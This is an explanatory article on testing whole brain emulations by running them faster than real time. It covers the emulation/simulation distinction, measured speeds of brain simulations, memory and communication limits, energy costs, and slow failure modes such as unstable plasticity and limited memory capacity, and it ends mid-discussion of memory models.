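# Testing uploaded minds by running them faster than real time

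## What does it mean to test an uploaded mind by running it fast?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building from the scan a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). Later writers have largely kept the terms used in that technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. The popular name for the technology is uploading, and the emulation of a particular person is called an upload.

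An emulation would be a program, so it could run as fast as its hardware allowed. If it could run much faster than a living brain, observers could watch centuries of its life in months. They could then find out whether such a mind stays sane, capable and recognisably the same person before anyone relied on it or gave up their biological life to be uploaded.

Any test of an uploaded mind is still only a plan, because nobody can yet build an emulation of a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) placed all human work at the proof-of-concept stage as of September of that year. The largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, was about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. People had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Research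 groups have run networks approaching the human brain in size, but with simplified cells and no real person's wiring. Work on the fruit fly is much further along. Complete wiring diagrams exist, and models that use them have correctly predicted neural responses in feeding and grooming.

### How an emulation would work

Ideally, researchers would begin by recording the activity of neurons while the subject is alive, both to set the numbers in the later model and to check the model against. Mapping comes next and, with present methods, happens after death. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Modellers then turn the map into equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, how strongly each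 synapse passes signals on, and how activity changes those strengths over time. These lasting changes, called plasticity, are the basis of learning, and a long test largely tests whether the modellers got them right. The computer runs the model by advancing the state of the whole network in small steps of biological time.

An emulated brain needs a body and surroundings to be tested properly. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a separate program for each of the three. The brain program sends out motor signals, the body program turns them into movement, the environment program works out the effects, and sensory signals return to the brain. They cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days, so a brain running without a body would probably deteriorate even if the emulation were good. A robot body could replace the simulated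 one at ordinary speed, but it could hardly do so in a fast run. Limbs and falling objects do not speed up along with the brain, so a fast test has to take place in a simulated world.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation, and the difference determines whether a long run is useful. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model that has learned from one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

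The roadmap also defines the distinction mathematically. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at step t, I its input and O its output. The brain follows x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)), where f gives the next state and g turns a state into behaviour. A program with rules F and G simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from how the states are labelled.

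In this definition, t counts steps, and it doesn't matter how long a computer takes over each one. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom can allow for "a speed difference" between an emulation and its original. But the brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, and no program could track such a system exactly. They therefore suggest a softer standard, which is that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done. Three centuries of emulated life would then be one of many lives the person could have had, so a tester has no single correct future to compare with the run.

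Telling an emulation from an imitation may take a long run, because most large-scale recordings of brain activity last minutes to hours, and a model could match all of them and still go wrong in its second year. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical case in which engineers cannot recover the brain's own learning rules and fill the gap with machine learning. The resulting hybrid is just like a human over thirty seconds but slowly diverges because its learning rules differ from the brain's. The essay also argues that the minimum standard for an emulation in the 2025 report does not seem to require any modelling of plasticity. No one has observed such a hybrid, but a run of some decades might expose this kind of fault, which an afternoon of questions would miss.

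### The test, step by step

No published work appears to set out the whole procedure. Put together from its parts, it would go roughly as follows.

1. The operators save a checkpoint, which is a complete record of the emulation's state, and set it aside.
2. They start a copy from that checkpoint in a simulated body and world, and run brain, body and world together at high speed.
3. At regular intervals of simulated time they save a further checkpoint and examine the copy's memory, reasoning and personality, along with the activity of the network itself.
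4. When the run reaches its planned length, or the copy has plainly broken down, they decide whether to go ahead with the commitment that prompted the test.

If they do go ahead, they start the emulation from the original checkpoint and not from the copy that has lived for centuries. The result is thus a prediction about a younger mind, drawn from the history of an older one that began in the same state. (The older one may itself be a person with claims on the operators, which is a serious objection to the whole exercise.)

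Running an uploaded mind fast lets researchers finish a long test sooner. Speed-up is simulated time divided by wall-clock time, the time on an ordinary clock outside the computer. At a speed-up of 1, a test of 300 simulated years takes 300 years, so nobody who ordered it will live to see the result. At 10 it takes 30 years, and at 1,000 it takes about 110 days.

At a speed-up of 1,000, an hour of an examiner's time is about six weeks of the copy's life, so the operators would have to slow the copy down for any conversation. Thirty day-long examinations, one for each simulated decade, would add a month to a run of less than four months. It would be better to examine duplicates started from the saved checkpoints while the main run continues, which would also keep the copy in the main run from getting practice at the tests.

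Whether an emulation could run at 1,000 times real time depends mostly on computing power. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, write that, with enough of it, an emulation could almost trivially run at any multiple of real time, faster or slower. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that early emulations would run slower than the brain if computing power was scarce.

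### What the test is supposed to inform

The decision at the end of the procedure could be any of several, and the test does not serve them equally well.

Fast testing fits best where an emulation already exists and somebody wants to give it a lasting role. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue, discusses a proposal to upload AI alignment researchers and run them faster than real time. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) suggests uploading several AI safety researchers at once, to guard against one emulation behaving badly. A checkpoint of such an emulation can be tested before its job begins. But if the job itself runs fast, much of the advantage disappears. An emulation working at a speed-up of 1,000 lives a thousand years in each calendar year, so a clean test of 300 years covers only its first 110 days of service. A test copy running at the same speed would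 need a full calendar year to cover each calendar year of service, so the test saves time only if it runs faster than the job.

Making many copies from one saved state carries a different risk, because every copy inherits any hidden fault. A long test matters more the longer the copies will live. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, describes an economy in which most emulations are temporary copies that their owners delete after a short task, so nobody needs to know how they would fare at age 300. Copies that live for centuries would need the test, and a failure among them would be harder to contain.

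If a living brain could be scanned without destroying it, a person could see the test results before deciding whether to give up the biological original. They would go home after the scan and learn some four months later how a copy got through three centuries. Sandberg and Bostrom judge that such scanning looks hard compared with slicing up preserved tissue, for which small-scale demonstrations already exist. They mention nanometre-scale medical devices as one possible route.

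If the scan is destructive, testing a person's emulation can't help that person decide whether to be scanned. The operators must scan the brain, and so destroy it, before they have an emulation to test. Running the emulation faster doesn't help, because the person has already made the choice before the first simulated year begins.

Only other people's emulations could inform that choice, so the first volunteer would have no such evidence. If fifty earlier uploads had come through 300 simulated years in good condition, the fifty-first candidate would have real evidence about the neuron equations, plasticity rules and numerical methods that all of them share. The candidate would have much weaker evidence about their own future scan. Linssen and Koene point out that synapses missed in reconstruction could erase or distort memories, and such errors may differ from one brain to the next. The earlier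 uploads may also be unrepresentative. *Uploading Brain into Computer* recommends that the first people uploaded be of an appropriate age, with no physical trauma to the brain and no mental disorder. That is sensible for a first attempt, but it makes the results a poor guide for a candidate with a brain disease, who may have the strongest reason to consider uploading.

A test can still be useful after a destructive scan, because the scan data survive. If a copy breaks down in its eightieth year, the engineers can correct the model and start again from the same scan. But they can correct only what the data allow. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy captures very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. If the breakdown comes from something the microscope never recorded, the engineers can't go back and measure it, because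 the scan destroyed the tissue.

### Where the idea comes from

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) already contained most of the elements of such a test. The essay is mainly about wages and population in a world where people can copy themselves, but it assumes backups and uploads that run many times faster than brains. One worked example uses a speed of about 260 times, at which 300 years pass in about fourteen months. Hanson also raised the worry that uploads might go mad in some unknown way, or gradually lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of subjective experience, which would be the reason to run such a test. In the essay, investors respond by putting their training into backups saved before the age at which these problems begin. Hanson did not suggest finding that age by running a copy ahead.

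*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) introduces the testing of copies as a way to produce emulations whose loyalties others can trust. Copies of one saved state would undergo exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations, while observers inspected their software directly. Because copies might change their values later, Shulman proposed deleting each one after a limited time and replacing it with a fresh copy. This is an alternative to the long test, because nobody has to know how a copy would behave after a century if none lives past a month. It suits a workforce, provided the workers consent, but not a person who uploads in order to go on living.

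Other proposals test how accurately the mind was copied but not how it ages. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the original questions the copy by text about secrets, preferences and recent dreams, immediately after copying and before the copy has learned anything new. Linssen and Koene likewise see a case for a first round of tests directly after the upload, because becoming an upload may change a person's desires and personality and so make later comparisons less clear. They consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. They also raise the possibility that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it, and tests on the first day could not rule that out.

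The closest match is a passage in Karnofsky's *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* (2021). A person makes a copy who meditates for several years, possibly sped up, and the person takes up meditation only if the copy likes the results. As in the fast-run test, a copy goes first and the original then decides. But Karnofsky is asking whether meditation suits the person, and he assumes that the copy is sound and that a sped-up year counts as a year.

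A fast run is a useful test of the emulation itself only if two conditions hold. First, the emulation must behave the same way at both speeds. By definition, a change of speed alone makes no difference to an emulation, but this holds only if the program takes the same steps and receives the same inputs, and engineers seeking a thousandfold speed-up will be tempted to change both. Second, the run must exercise whatever could go wrong, which engineers call coverage. At a thousandfold speed-up, a copy could spend three hundred years in a quiet simulated house in less than four months and finish in excellent order, but the run would not have tested it under harder conditions or on older computers.

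## How fast can brain simulations run, and what limits them?

A simulation of a small patch of cortex has run twenty times faster than real time, while one with as many neurons as a human brain ran about sixty-five times slower. Neither is an emulation, because neither reproduces the measured wiring of a particular brain. They are still the best guide to the computing power a fast run would need, since an emulation of a person would require at least as much computation per neuron, and probably much more.

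Specialists usually report the real-time factor, which is wall-clock time divided by simulated time. It is the inverse of speed-up, so a factor of 0.05 means a speed-up of 20. The figures below are speed-ups or running times.

### Speeds measured so far

Much of the evidence comes from the cortical microcircuit model, published in 2014, which many groups have run on different machines. It represents the network under about a square millimetre of cortical surface, with some 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks the total away, and sends a brief pulse, called a spike, if the total crosses a threshold. The program updates every neuron at least once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. When the model first appeared, one simulated second took several minutes to compute, according to *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues,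 2025), a review of the efforts to speed it up.

Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, ran the model on two ordinary servers with 128 processor cores each and got a speed-up of between 1.7 and 1.9. They used general-purpose software without tuning it to this network. They wanted speed because learning and development take hours or days, and a fast simulation lets researchers watch them in less time. This is close to the reason for testing an upload this way.

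Others have since gone faster. The review by Senk and colleagues lists two results from 2023, a speed-up of 3.7 on a single consumer graphics card and one of 20 on a cluster of 35 FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. At a speed-up of 20, a test of 300 simulated years would take 15 years.

Analogue chips are much faster still, because they do not calculate the neuron equations. On the BrainScaleS system, each neuron has its own electrical circuit, whose voltage rises and falls as the cell's would, but 10,000 times faster. At that speed, three centuries of simulated time would take eleven days. But the network has to fit on a silicon wafer, and Senk and colleagues report that only a scaled-down version of the microcircuit currently fits. Even if each wafer held the full microcircuit, 86 billion neurons would need more than a million wafers. Linssen and Koene add that electrical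 noise and small differences between components limit how accurately analogue hardware can represent anything. This could also be a nuisance for a test that relies on checkpoints, since a state saved from one wafer might continue slightly differently on another.

The microcircuit's connections are drawn at random from statistics for each cell type. The fruit fly is a harder and more relevant case because its wiring has been measured. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman et al., 2025) describes a model of the whole fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, run on twelve Loihi 2 chips. These Intel processors are neuromorphic, meaning that they imitate the brain's layout by using many simple units, each with a little memory beside it. The researchers stimulated about twenty sugar-sensing neurons and let the activity spread. The chips simulated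 one second in 54 milliseconds, nearly 19 times faster than real time, whereas standard software on a conventional processor took 4.4 seconds.

Only about 0.3% of the fly's neurons were active in that experiment. When the group made every neuron fire at a steady background rate, the chips slowed down sharply. At five spikes a second they only just kept up with real time, and at forty they needed 5.8 seconds for each simulated second, though the standard software needed 14. The speed-up of a brain simulation therefore depends on what the brain is doing as well as on the hardware, and anyone who has promised a result in 110 days needs enough hardware for periods of high activity.

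The most economical fly model, from *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026), fits the whole central nervous system of a male fly, including the nerve cord, on one low-cost FPGA. The model has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, and it ran about 15% faster than real time while processing images of handwritten digits. Here too the speed varied with the input, and the model fell behind real time by about 8% when shown a continuous all-white image.

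In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems presented a simulated fly brain controlling a simulated fly body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company connected more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a body in MuJoCo, a program that calculates the physics of moving objects. It plans to do the same for a mouse within two years. Eon's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly as a work in progress. In response, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, trained a simulation based on a worm's wiring to move a simulated fly body, as reported in The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's network can do that, a convincingly moving fly is weak evidence that its brain model is right. Eon's demonstration also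 shows that simulating a body requires computing that brain-only benchmarks leave out. At a speed-up of 1,000, the physics program has to simulate a thousand seconds of movement every second while continually exchanging signals with the brain program.

Simulations of mammalian brains, which are far larger, run slower than real time. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model includes each neuron's branches rather than treating the neuron as a single point that adds up inputs. Simulating one second took about 32 seconds, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

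In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) simulated a human-scale network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a large cluster of graphics processors (GPUs). One simulated second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about seven times a second on average, 79 seconds at fifteen, and 119 seconds at thirty. Progress has been quick: they cite an earlier run on Japan's K computer that needed 2,481 seconds to simulate one second of a network of only 1.86 billion neurons. But at 65 seconds per simulated second, a 300-year test would take 19,500 years. To finish it in 110 days, the same model would have to run 65,000 times faster.

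Even that comparison is generous, because the model is much simpler than a brain. Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, notes in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that the model's neurons had about 600 synapses each on average, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain. The Fudan University team that built the model estimated its wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show a single cell. The simulation covered about five minutes of biological time.

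In the largest run so far, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes, or separate computers, of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. Its main results concern size and efficiency more than speed relative to a living brain, and they are most useful for seeing what takes up the computing time.

| Model | Hardware | Speed-up | Time for 300 simulated years | Source |
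|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down microcircuit | BrainScaleS analogue wafer | 10,000 | 11 days | Senk and colleagues |
| Microcircuit, about 80,000 neurons | 35 FPGAs | 20 | 15 years | Senk and colleagues |
| Microcircuit | One graphics card | 3.7 | 82 years | Senk and colleagues |
| Microcircuit | Two server computers | 1.7–1.9 | 160–180 years | Kurth and colleagues |
| Fly brain, few neurons active | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 19 | 16 years | Wang and colleagues |
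| Fly brain, all neurons at 40 spikes a second | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.17 | 1,700 years | Wang and colleagues |
| Fly brain and nerve cord | One FPGA | 1.15 | 260 years | Ye |
| Mouse cortex, detailed neurons | Fugaku supercomputer | 0.03 | 9,600 years | *Simulation of How Brain Works* |
| Human scale, simple neurons | GPU cluster | 0.008–0.015 | 19,500–35,600 years | Lu and colleagues |

The times for 300 years are extrapolations, since benchmark runs typically cover seconds of simulated time. The rows also don't give a clean comparison of hardware, because the models differ in detail and in how active they are. Size alone doesn't fully explain the slow results. Lu and colleagues mention a simulation of a cat-sized cerebellum, with a billion neurons, that reached real time in 2019. They describe the cerebellum's structure as regular and repetitive, and regular wiring is much easier to divide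 among processors than the irregular mix of long and short connections in the rest of the brain.

### Memory

Lu and colleagues found that memory access and communication, rather than arithmetic, took up their simulation's running time. Zanichelli and colleagues reach the same conclusion for simulations of mammalian brains in general. Schons estimates that the simplest possible human-scale model would need about 20,000 GPUs, and that most of their running time would go to moving data.

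A brain simulation must first fit in memory. Wang and colleagues assume the human brain has 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, which is at the high end of estimates, and calculate that storing the synapses' strengths alone would take about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Feng and colleagues' whole-brain model has a tenth as many synapses, but it still needed the combined memory of at least 4,608 nodes.

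The processors must then fetch the data repeatedly. At each update step, they read the state of every neuron, calculate the new state and write it back. Whenever a neuron fires, they also look up all its outgoing connections, whose targets are scattered across memory. Each lookup supports only a tiny calculation, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

Ye's fly model was already too large for the fast memory inside the chip. Describing each neuron took 41 bits, so the whole network needed 6.83 million bits, but the memory could hold only 6.27 million. Storing the neurons on a separate memory chip would have meant transferring about 17 gigabytes a second, nearly seven times what the connection could carry. Ye made the network fit by compressing each neuron to 24 bits, which barely changed the overall activity but shifted the exact timing of most spikes.

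As a crude estimate, simulating 86 billion neurons at the same 41 bits per neuron would generate about 9 petabytes of memory traffic a second at ordinary speed, and 9 exabytes a second at a speed-up of 1,000. By the specifications Feng and colleagues give for LineShine, the fastest memory in the 18,432 nodes they used can move about 0.15 exabytes a second in total. That is about a sixtieth of what the faster run would need, and the estimate leaves out synapses. Neuromorphic chips avoid much of the traffic by keeping each neuron's data beside the circuit that updates it, but each chip holds few neurons. Wang and colleagues fitted about 11,500 on each Loihi 2 chip, and at that density a human brain would take more than seven million chips.

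### The cost of plasticity

Several of the best results in the table depend on the synapses never changing. Feng and colleagues save most of their memory by not storing synapses. Connections in their model are random but fixed, so the computer can regenerate a neuron's connections from a stored seed number each time the neuron fires. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about 22% of the original. Senk and colleagues describe similar savings for the microcircuit, where an engineer can replace all the synaptic strengths in a population with one average value and still pass the benchmark's accuracy checks.

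Neither method would work for an emulation. A person's wiring has to be measured and can't be regenerated from a formula, and learning changes the strength of individual synapses in ways that depend on that person's history. The computer would therefore have to store every synapse separately. It would also have to write to that memory as the synapses changed, and track how recently the neurons on either side of each synapse had fired, because many learning rules depend on the order of the two spikes.

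Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because there is too little biological evidence to set its parameters for a whole brain. The fly models of Wang and colleagues and of Ye also have fixed connections. Kurth and colleagues stored each connection explicitly, so their software could have supported learning, but they did not switch it on. Senk and colleagues expect the microcircuit to run more slowly than their table indicates once it includes slow processes such as long-term plasticity, and they write that researchers still cannot study such processes in larger models, even with the best software. Without plasticity the copy could form no lasting memories, so there would be little reason to watch it for more than a few days, let alone the centuries the test is meant to cover. The measured speeds are therefore for a simpler task than the test requires, and nobody has measured how much slower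 a simulation with plasticity would run at human scale.

### Why adding chips stops helping

More hardware reliably makes larger simulations possible. When Feng and colleagues enlarged the network in step with the machine, from 144 nodes to 18,432, computing time stayed almost constant. But a fast-run test requires running a network of fixed size in less time, and the returns from adding hardware diminish there. For a model of half a brain, going from 2,304 nodes to 9,216 achieved 93% of the ideal speedup. Doubling the nodes again to 18,432 lowered this to 71%, because the computers could no longer finish communicating while they were calculating. If both percentages are relative to the smallest run, as is usual, the last doubling made the simulation only about 1.5 times faster.

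Brain simulations are hard to speed up because the state of the brain at each step depends on its state at the step before. No computer can start on the copy's second century until it has finished the first. Running three hundred copies in parallel for a year each is easy, but it wouldn't show what happens in year 200. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 300 years takes about 95 trillion consecutive steps. Finishing them in 110 days leaves 100 nanoseconds for each. Ye's chip has 8,000 clock cycles for each step at real time, and would have eight at a speed-up of 1,000.

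Processors working on different parts of the brain must also exchange spikes. They need not do so at every step, because a spike takes time to reach its target in a real brain, and the computer can use that delay to deliver the message. Suppose the shortest delay between neurons on different chips is *d*, and a message takes a time *L* to get from one chip to another. Suppose too that the neurons need an amount of computing *W* to advance by *d*, shared among *N* chips that each do *r* units of work per second. If the chips calculate and then communicate, the speed-up is

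S = d / (W/(Nr) + L).

Adding chips reduces W/(Nr) but not L, so the speed-up cannot exceed d/L however many chips are used. Overlapping calculation with communication can bring the speed-up closer to this limit but does not raise it.

At a speed-up of 1,000, a biological delay of 1 millisecond becomes 1 microsecond of wall-clock time. The machine has to calculate which neurons fire and deliver their spikes within that time. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so signals could in principle cross a large machine hall, but messages also have to pass through network hardware. On LineShine, a single hop between nodes takes 1.07 microseconds, which limits the speed-up to about 930. Messages that need several hops lower the limit further. If some of the delays between chips are only 0.1 milliseconds, the shortest in the microcircuit model, the limit falls to about 93.

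A well-designed machine could do better than these figures. Nearby neurons tend to have the shortest delays, so engineers could put neighbours on the same chip and use the connections between chips for neurons that are further apart. Feng and colleagues already exploit long delays by sending spikes before they are due. They also bundle small messages together, because the average message is only 357 bytes and would use about 4% of a link's capacity if sent alone. But the speed of light eventually sets a limit. At a speed-up of one million, a 1-millisecond delay shrinks to a nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres, so any two neurons with a delay that short would have to be within that distance of each other.

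Graphics processors have an additional overhead. Senk and colleagues explain that one widely used program has to start four separate tasks on the GPU for each update step, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The resulting 10 microseconds per step limit the speed-up to about 10, no matter how quickly the GPU does the arithmetic. Longer steps would ease this, though only for some workloads. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the fly model's step from 0.1 milliseconds to 1 millisecond, the quiet sugar experiment ran more than four times faster, but the busiest case improved by only about a fifth, because most of its time went on delivering spikes. (Whether a run with longer steps still predicts the original is another matter.)

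For the microcircuit, Senk and colleagues think even a speed-up of 10 will be difficult on conventional processors without major progress in algorithms, while 100 looks plausible on specialised chips. A speed-up of 100 would shorten a 300-year test to three years, which is slow but still useful to somebody deciding whether to rely on an emulation. However, the projection is for a network that doesn't learn and is about a millionth the size of a human brain.

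### Is acceleration almost trivial?

Linssen and Koene remark that an emulation could almost trivially run at any speed, given enough computing power. This is true of the software, which would not need rewriting, and slowing an emulation down is trivial. More computing power can speed it up only until communication delays dominate, because adding chips increases the number of operations per second but does not shorten the time a message takes to get from one chip to another. Going faster than that would require a different kind of machine, with faster links or a much more compact layout. BrainScaleS suggests that such machines are possible for small networks. Linssen and Koene also point out that halving the update step typically doubles the computation, so an operator who wants a run that is both faster and more accurate will reach the limit sooner.

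In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) describes Robin Hanson's argument that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing hardware but roughly the same memory, because there is still only one brain to store. Hanson used this to estimate the slowest speed at which an emulation would be worth running. Below that speed, memory makes up most of the cost, so slowing down further saves little. His middle estimate was a ten-billionth of human speed.

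Applied to a test of fixed length, the argument has a slightly surprising result. Let *c* be the cost of computing one simulated year, *m* the cost of keeping the memory for one calendar year, and *S* the speed-up. A test of *Y* simulated years then costs

Y × (c + m/S).

A simulation takes the same number of steps at any speed, so the computing cost stays the same. The memory cost falls at higher speeds because the run ends sooner. A fast test would therefore cost no more in total than a slow one, but it would need far more hardware at once.

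Hanson's estimate also implies that at human speed memory costs almost nothing compared with computing. This is largely compatible with engineers' view that memory is the main bottleneck, because Hanson is counting the price of storing a brain's contents, which does not depend on speed, while the engineers are mostly concerned with how quickly processors can access those contents. The bandwidth for that access has to rise in proportion to speed, so it belongs with computing in the formula. *c* also does not stay constant near the communication ceiling. In the half-brain runs of Feng and colleagues, the last doubling of nodes added about 30% to the node-hours needed for each simulated second.

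Electricity use gives a rough idea of the scale of *c*. The 35-FPGA system used 48 billionths of a joule each time a spike crossed a synapse. If a human-scale network has 100 trillion synapses and each carries one spike a second, which is well below the firing rates Lu and colleagues used, it would consume 4.8 million joules per simulated second. That is 4.8 megawatts in real time and 4.8 gigawatts at a speed-up of 1,000, about the output of four or five large nuclear reactors. Over 300 simulated years, the total at either speed would be about 12.6 billion kilowatt-hours, or $1.3 billion at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting the hardware, the simulated world or the extra computation for plasticity. BrainScaleS uses about a quarter as much energy per synaptic event for the scaled-down microcircuit. By the estimates that Senk and colleagues cite, the brain uses less than a ten-thousandth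 as much per event as BrainScaleS, so today's energy use reflects current hardware and not a physical minimum.

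## What could go wrong over centuries that a short test would miss?

A test of 300 simulated years takes far more computation than a test of a week, so it is worth running only if some faults take years to appear. A fault can stay hidden that long because it grows slowly or because nothing has yet set it off. No human has been emulated yet, so the evidence comes from simulations of small networks, from artificial neural networks and from what people know about ageing minds. This evidence is much better for some faults than for others.

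### Unstable learning

In 1949, Donald Hebb proposed that the synapse between two connected neurons gets stronger when they are active together. Most models of learning in the brain use some version of this rule, called Hebbian plasticity. A stronger synapse makes the two neurons fire together more often, which strengthens the synapse further. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare this feedback to the shriek of a loudspeaker whose sound gets back into the microphone. Unless something limits the feedback, activity in the network grows until the neurons fire uncontrollably.

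Homeostatic plasticity works against this by pulling each neuron back towards its usual firing rate. In a classic experiment that Zenke and Gerstner describe, cultured neurons changed their rate when researchers altered the chemistry around them, then returned to normal over 24 hours. A neuron can restore its rate by multiplying the strengths of all its incoming synapses by the same factor, say 0.78. The synapses keep their relative strengths, so the neuron should keep most of what it has learned.

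The homeostatic changes that should keep Hebbian learning stable seem far too slow to do so. *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity* (Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli, 2017) reports that experimenters can induce Hebbian changes in seconds to minutes, while most homeostatic changes take hours or days. The paper illustrates the problem with a rod balanced on a moving cart. A controller that reacts to the rod's average angle over about the last 10 milliseconds keeps it upright. If the average covers about 200 milliseconds, the rod swings back and forth, and at 300 it falls. Slow correction also failed in a simulated network of 25,000 neurons. When homeostatic mechanisms took between three minutes and an hour to act, activity ran out of control within 10 to 20 seconds.

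A simple learning rule, known as Oja's rule, shows why speed matters. Let *x* be the activity of the sending neuron, *y* that of the receiving neuron, *w* the strength of the synapse and *η* the learning rate. The strength then changes at the rate

dw/dt = η(xy − wy²).

The term *xy* is Hebb's rule. The term *wy²* weakens the synapse, and it grows with the square of *y*, so it always catches up with *xy* as activity rises. This works only because *wy²* depends on the neuron's current activity. If the synapse responds to an average of past activity instead, the correction comes late and the synapse's strength can overshoot.

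Real brains are mostly stable, so something is missing from the models. Zenke and colleagues suggest that learning may be slower in a living brain than in the slices of tissue used for experiments, or that the brain has fast stabilising processes that nobody has yet identified. They discuss inhibitory neurons and the gas nitric oxide as candidates. Engineers building an emulation cannot search a scan for a mechanism that nobody can describe, so they would have to add a stabiliser of their own. The review *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) still finds considerable gaps in what is known about the timescales on which Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity interact. *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026) reports that no artificial system had achieved coordinated regulation across many timescales. Standard homeostatic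 rules do not guarantee stability either. *Paradoxical self-sustained dynamics emerge from orchestrated excitatory and inhibitory homeostatic plasticity rules* found variants of them stable only for a narrow range of settings.

A short test would catch most instability of this kind. Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner (2013), in *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector*, ran their network for up to 24 simulated hours while varying how quickly homeostasis reacted. When homeostasis took longer to react than a critical time, somewhere between seconds and minutes, the network failed in less than an hour. (Zenke and Gerstner think the published critical time could be wrong by a factor of five or ten, but hardly by a hundred.) However, when the group lowered the learning rate, a few networks that should have been stable failed after 22 hours, so a 20-hour test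 would have missed the problem. The group could prevent these late failures by lowering the maximum synapse strength, or by starting from the connections of a network that had already proved stable. They suspected that the late failures had a different cause from the early ones, perhaps structure that slowly forms in the network by itself.

Their mathematical analysis also suggests how a fault could stay hidden for much longer. A stable network recovers from small disturbances but not from large ones, and the largest disturbance it can survive shrinks as the reaction time approaches the critical value. An emulation close to that value might therefore behave normally for decades, until an unusually intense experience triggered something like a seizure. A long run would give this more chances to happen, provided the copy's life contains intense experiences.

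### Limited memory

A person who lives for centuries has to store far more than a brain normally does. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) reviews some thirty years of theory about what happens when networks store many memories. In these models, memories fade because new ones overwrite them, not because time passes. A test of the copy's memory therefore depends on how much the copy learns, and three centuries in which little happened would be a weak test.

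Models from the 1980s implied that the number of memories a network can hold grows in proportion to its number of synapses, *N*. These models assumed that synapses could get stronger without limit. Real synapses have a limited range, and Fusi cites an estimate that they have no more than 26 distinguishable strengths. Work by Amit, Fusi and Abbott showed that this limit makes an enormous difference to how many memories a network can hold.

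Take the simplest case, a synapse that is either strong or weak. Suppose each new memory has a probability *q* of changing any given synapse. A large *q* produces a vivid memory, because many synapses record it. But the next memories change the same synapses, and after *t* of them only a fraction (1 − q)<sup>t</sup> still hold the original record. For small *q*, the strength of the memory relative to the background noise is roughly

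q√N × e<sup>−qt</sup>.

The memory becomes irretrievable when this falls below some threshold. If the threshold is 1, that happens after ln(q√N)/q further memories. Synapses that change easily store strong memories, but these last for a time proportional only to log *N*. Synapses that rarely change, with *q* near 1/√N, keep memories for a time proportional to √N, but the memories are barely detectable even when new.

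The cascade model, which Fusi, Drew and Abbott published in 2005, avoids part of this trade-off by giving each synapse a series of hidden states. When experience repeatedly strengthens a synapse, the synapse moves into states that are harder to reverse, so it can learn quickly at one time and retain what it has stored at another. New memories are then strong and last for a time proportional to √N.

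Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved on this with a model they compare to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The level of liquid in the first beaker represents the strength of the synapse. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before and the tubes get narrower, so liquid poured into the first beaker spreads quickly to its neighbour and very slowly to the far end. Liquid also flows back, so the slow beakers can restore the levels in the fast ones. A memory fades as 1/√t, and its lifetime grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses.

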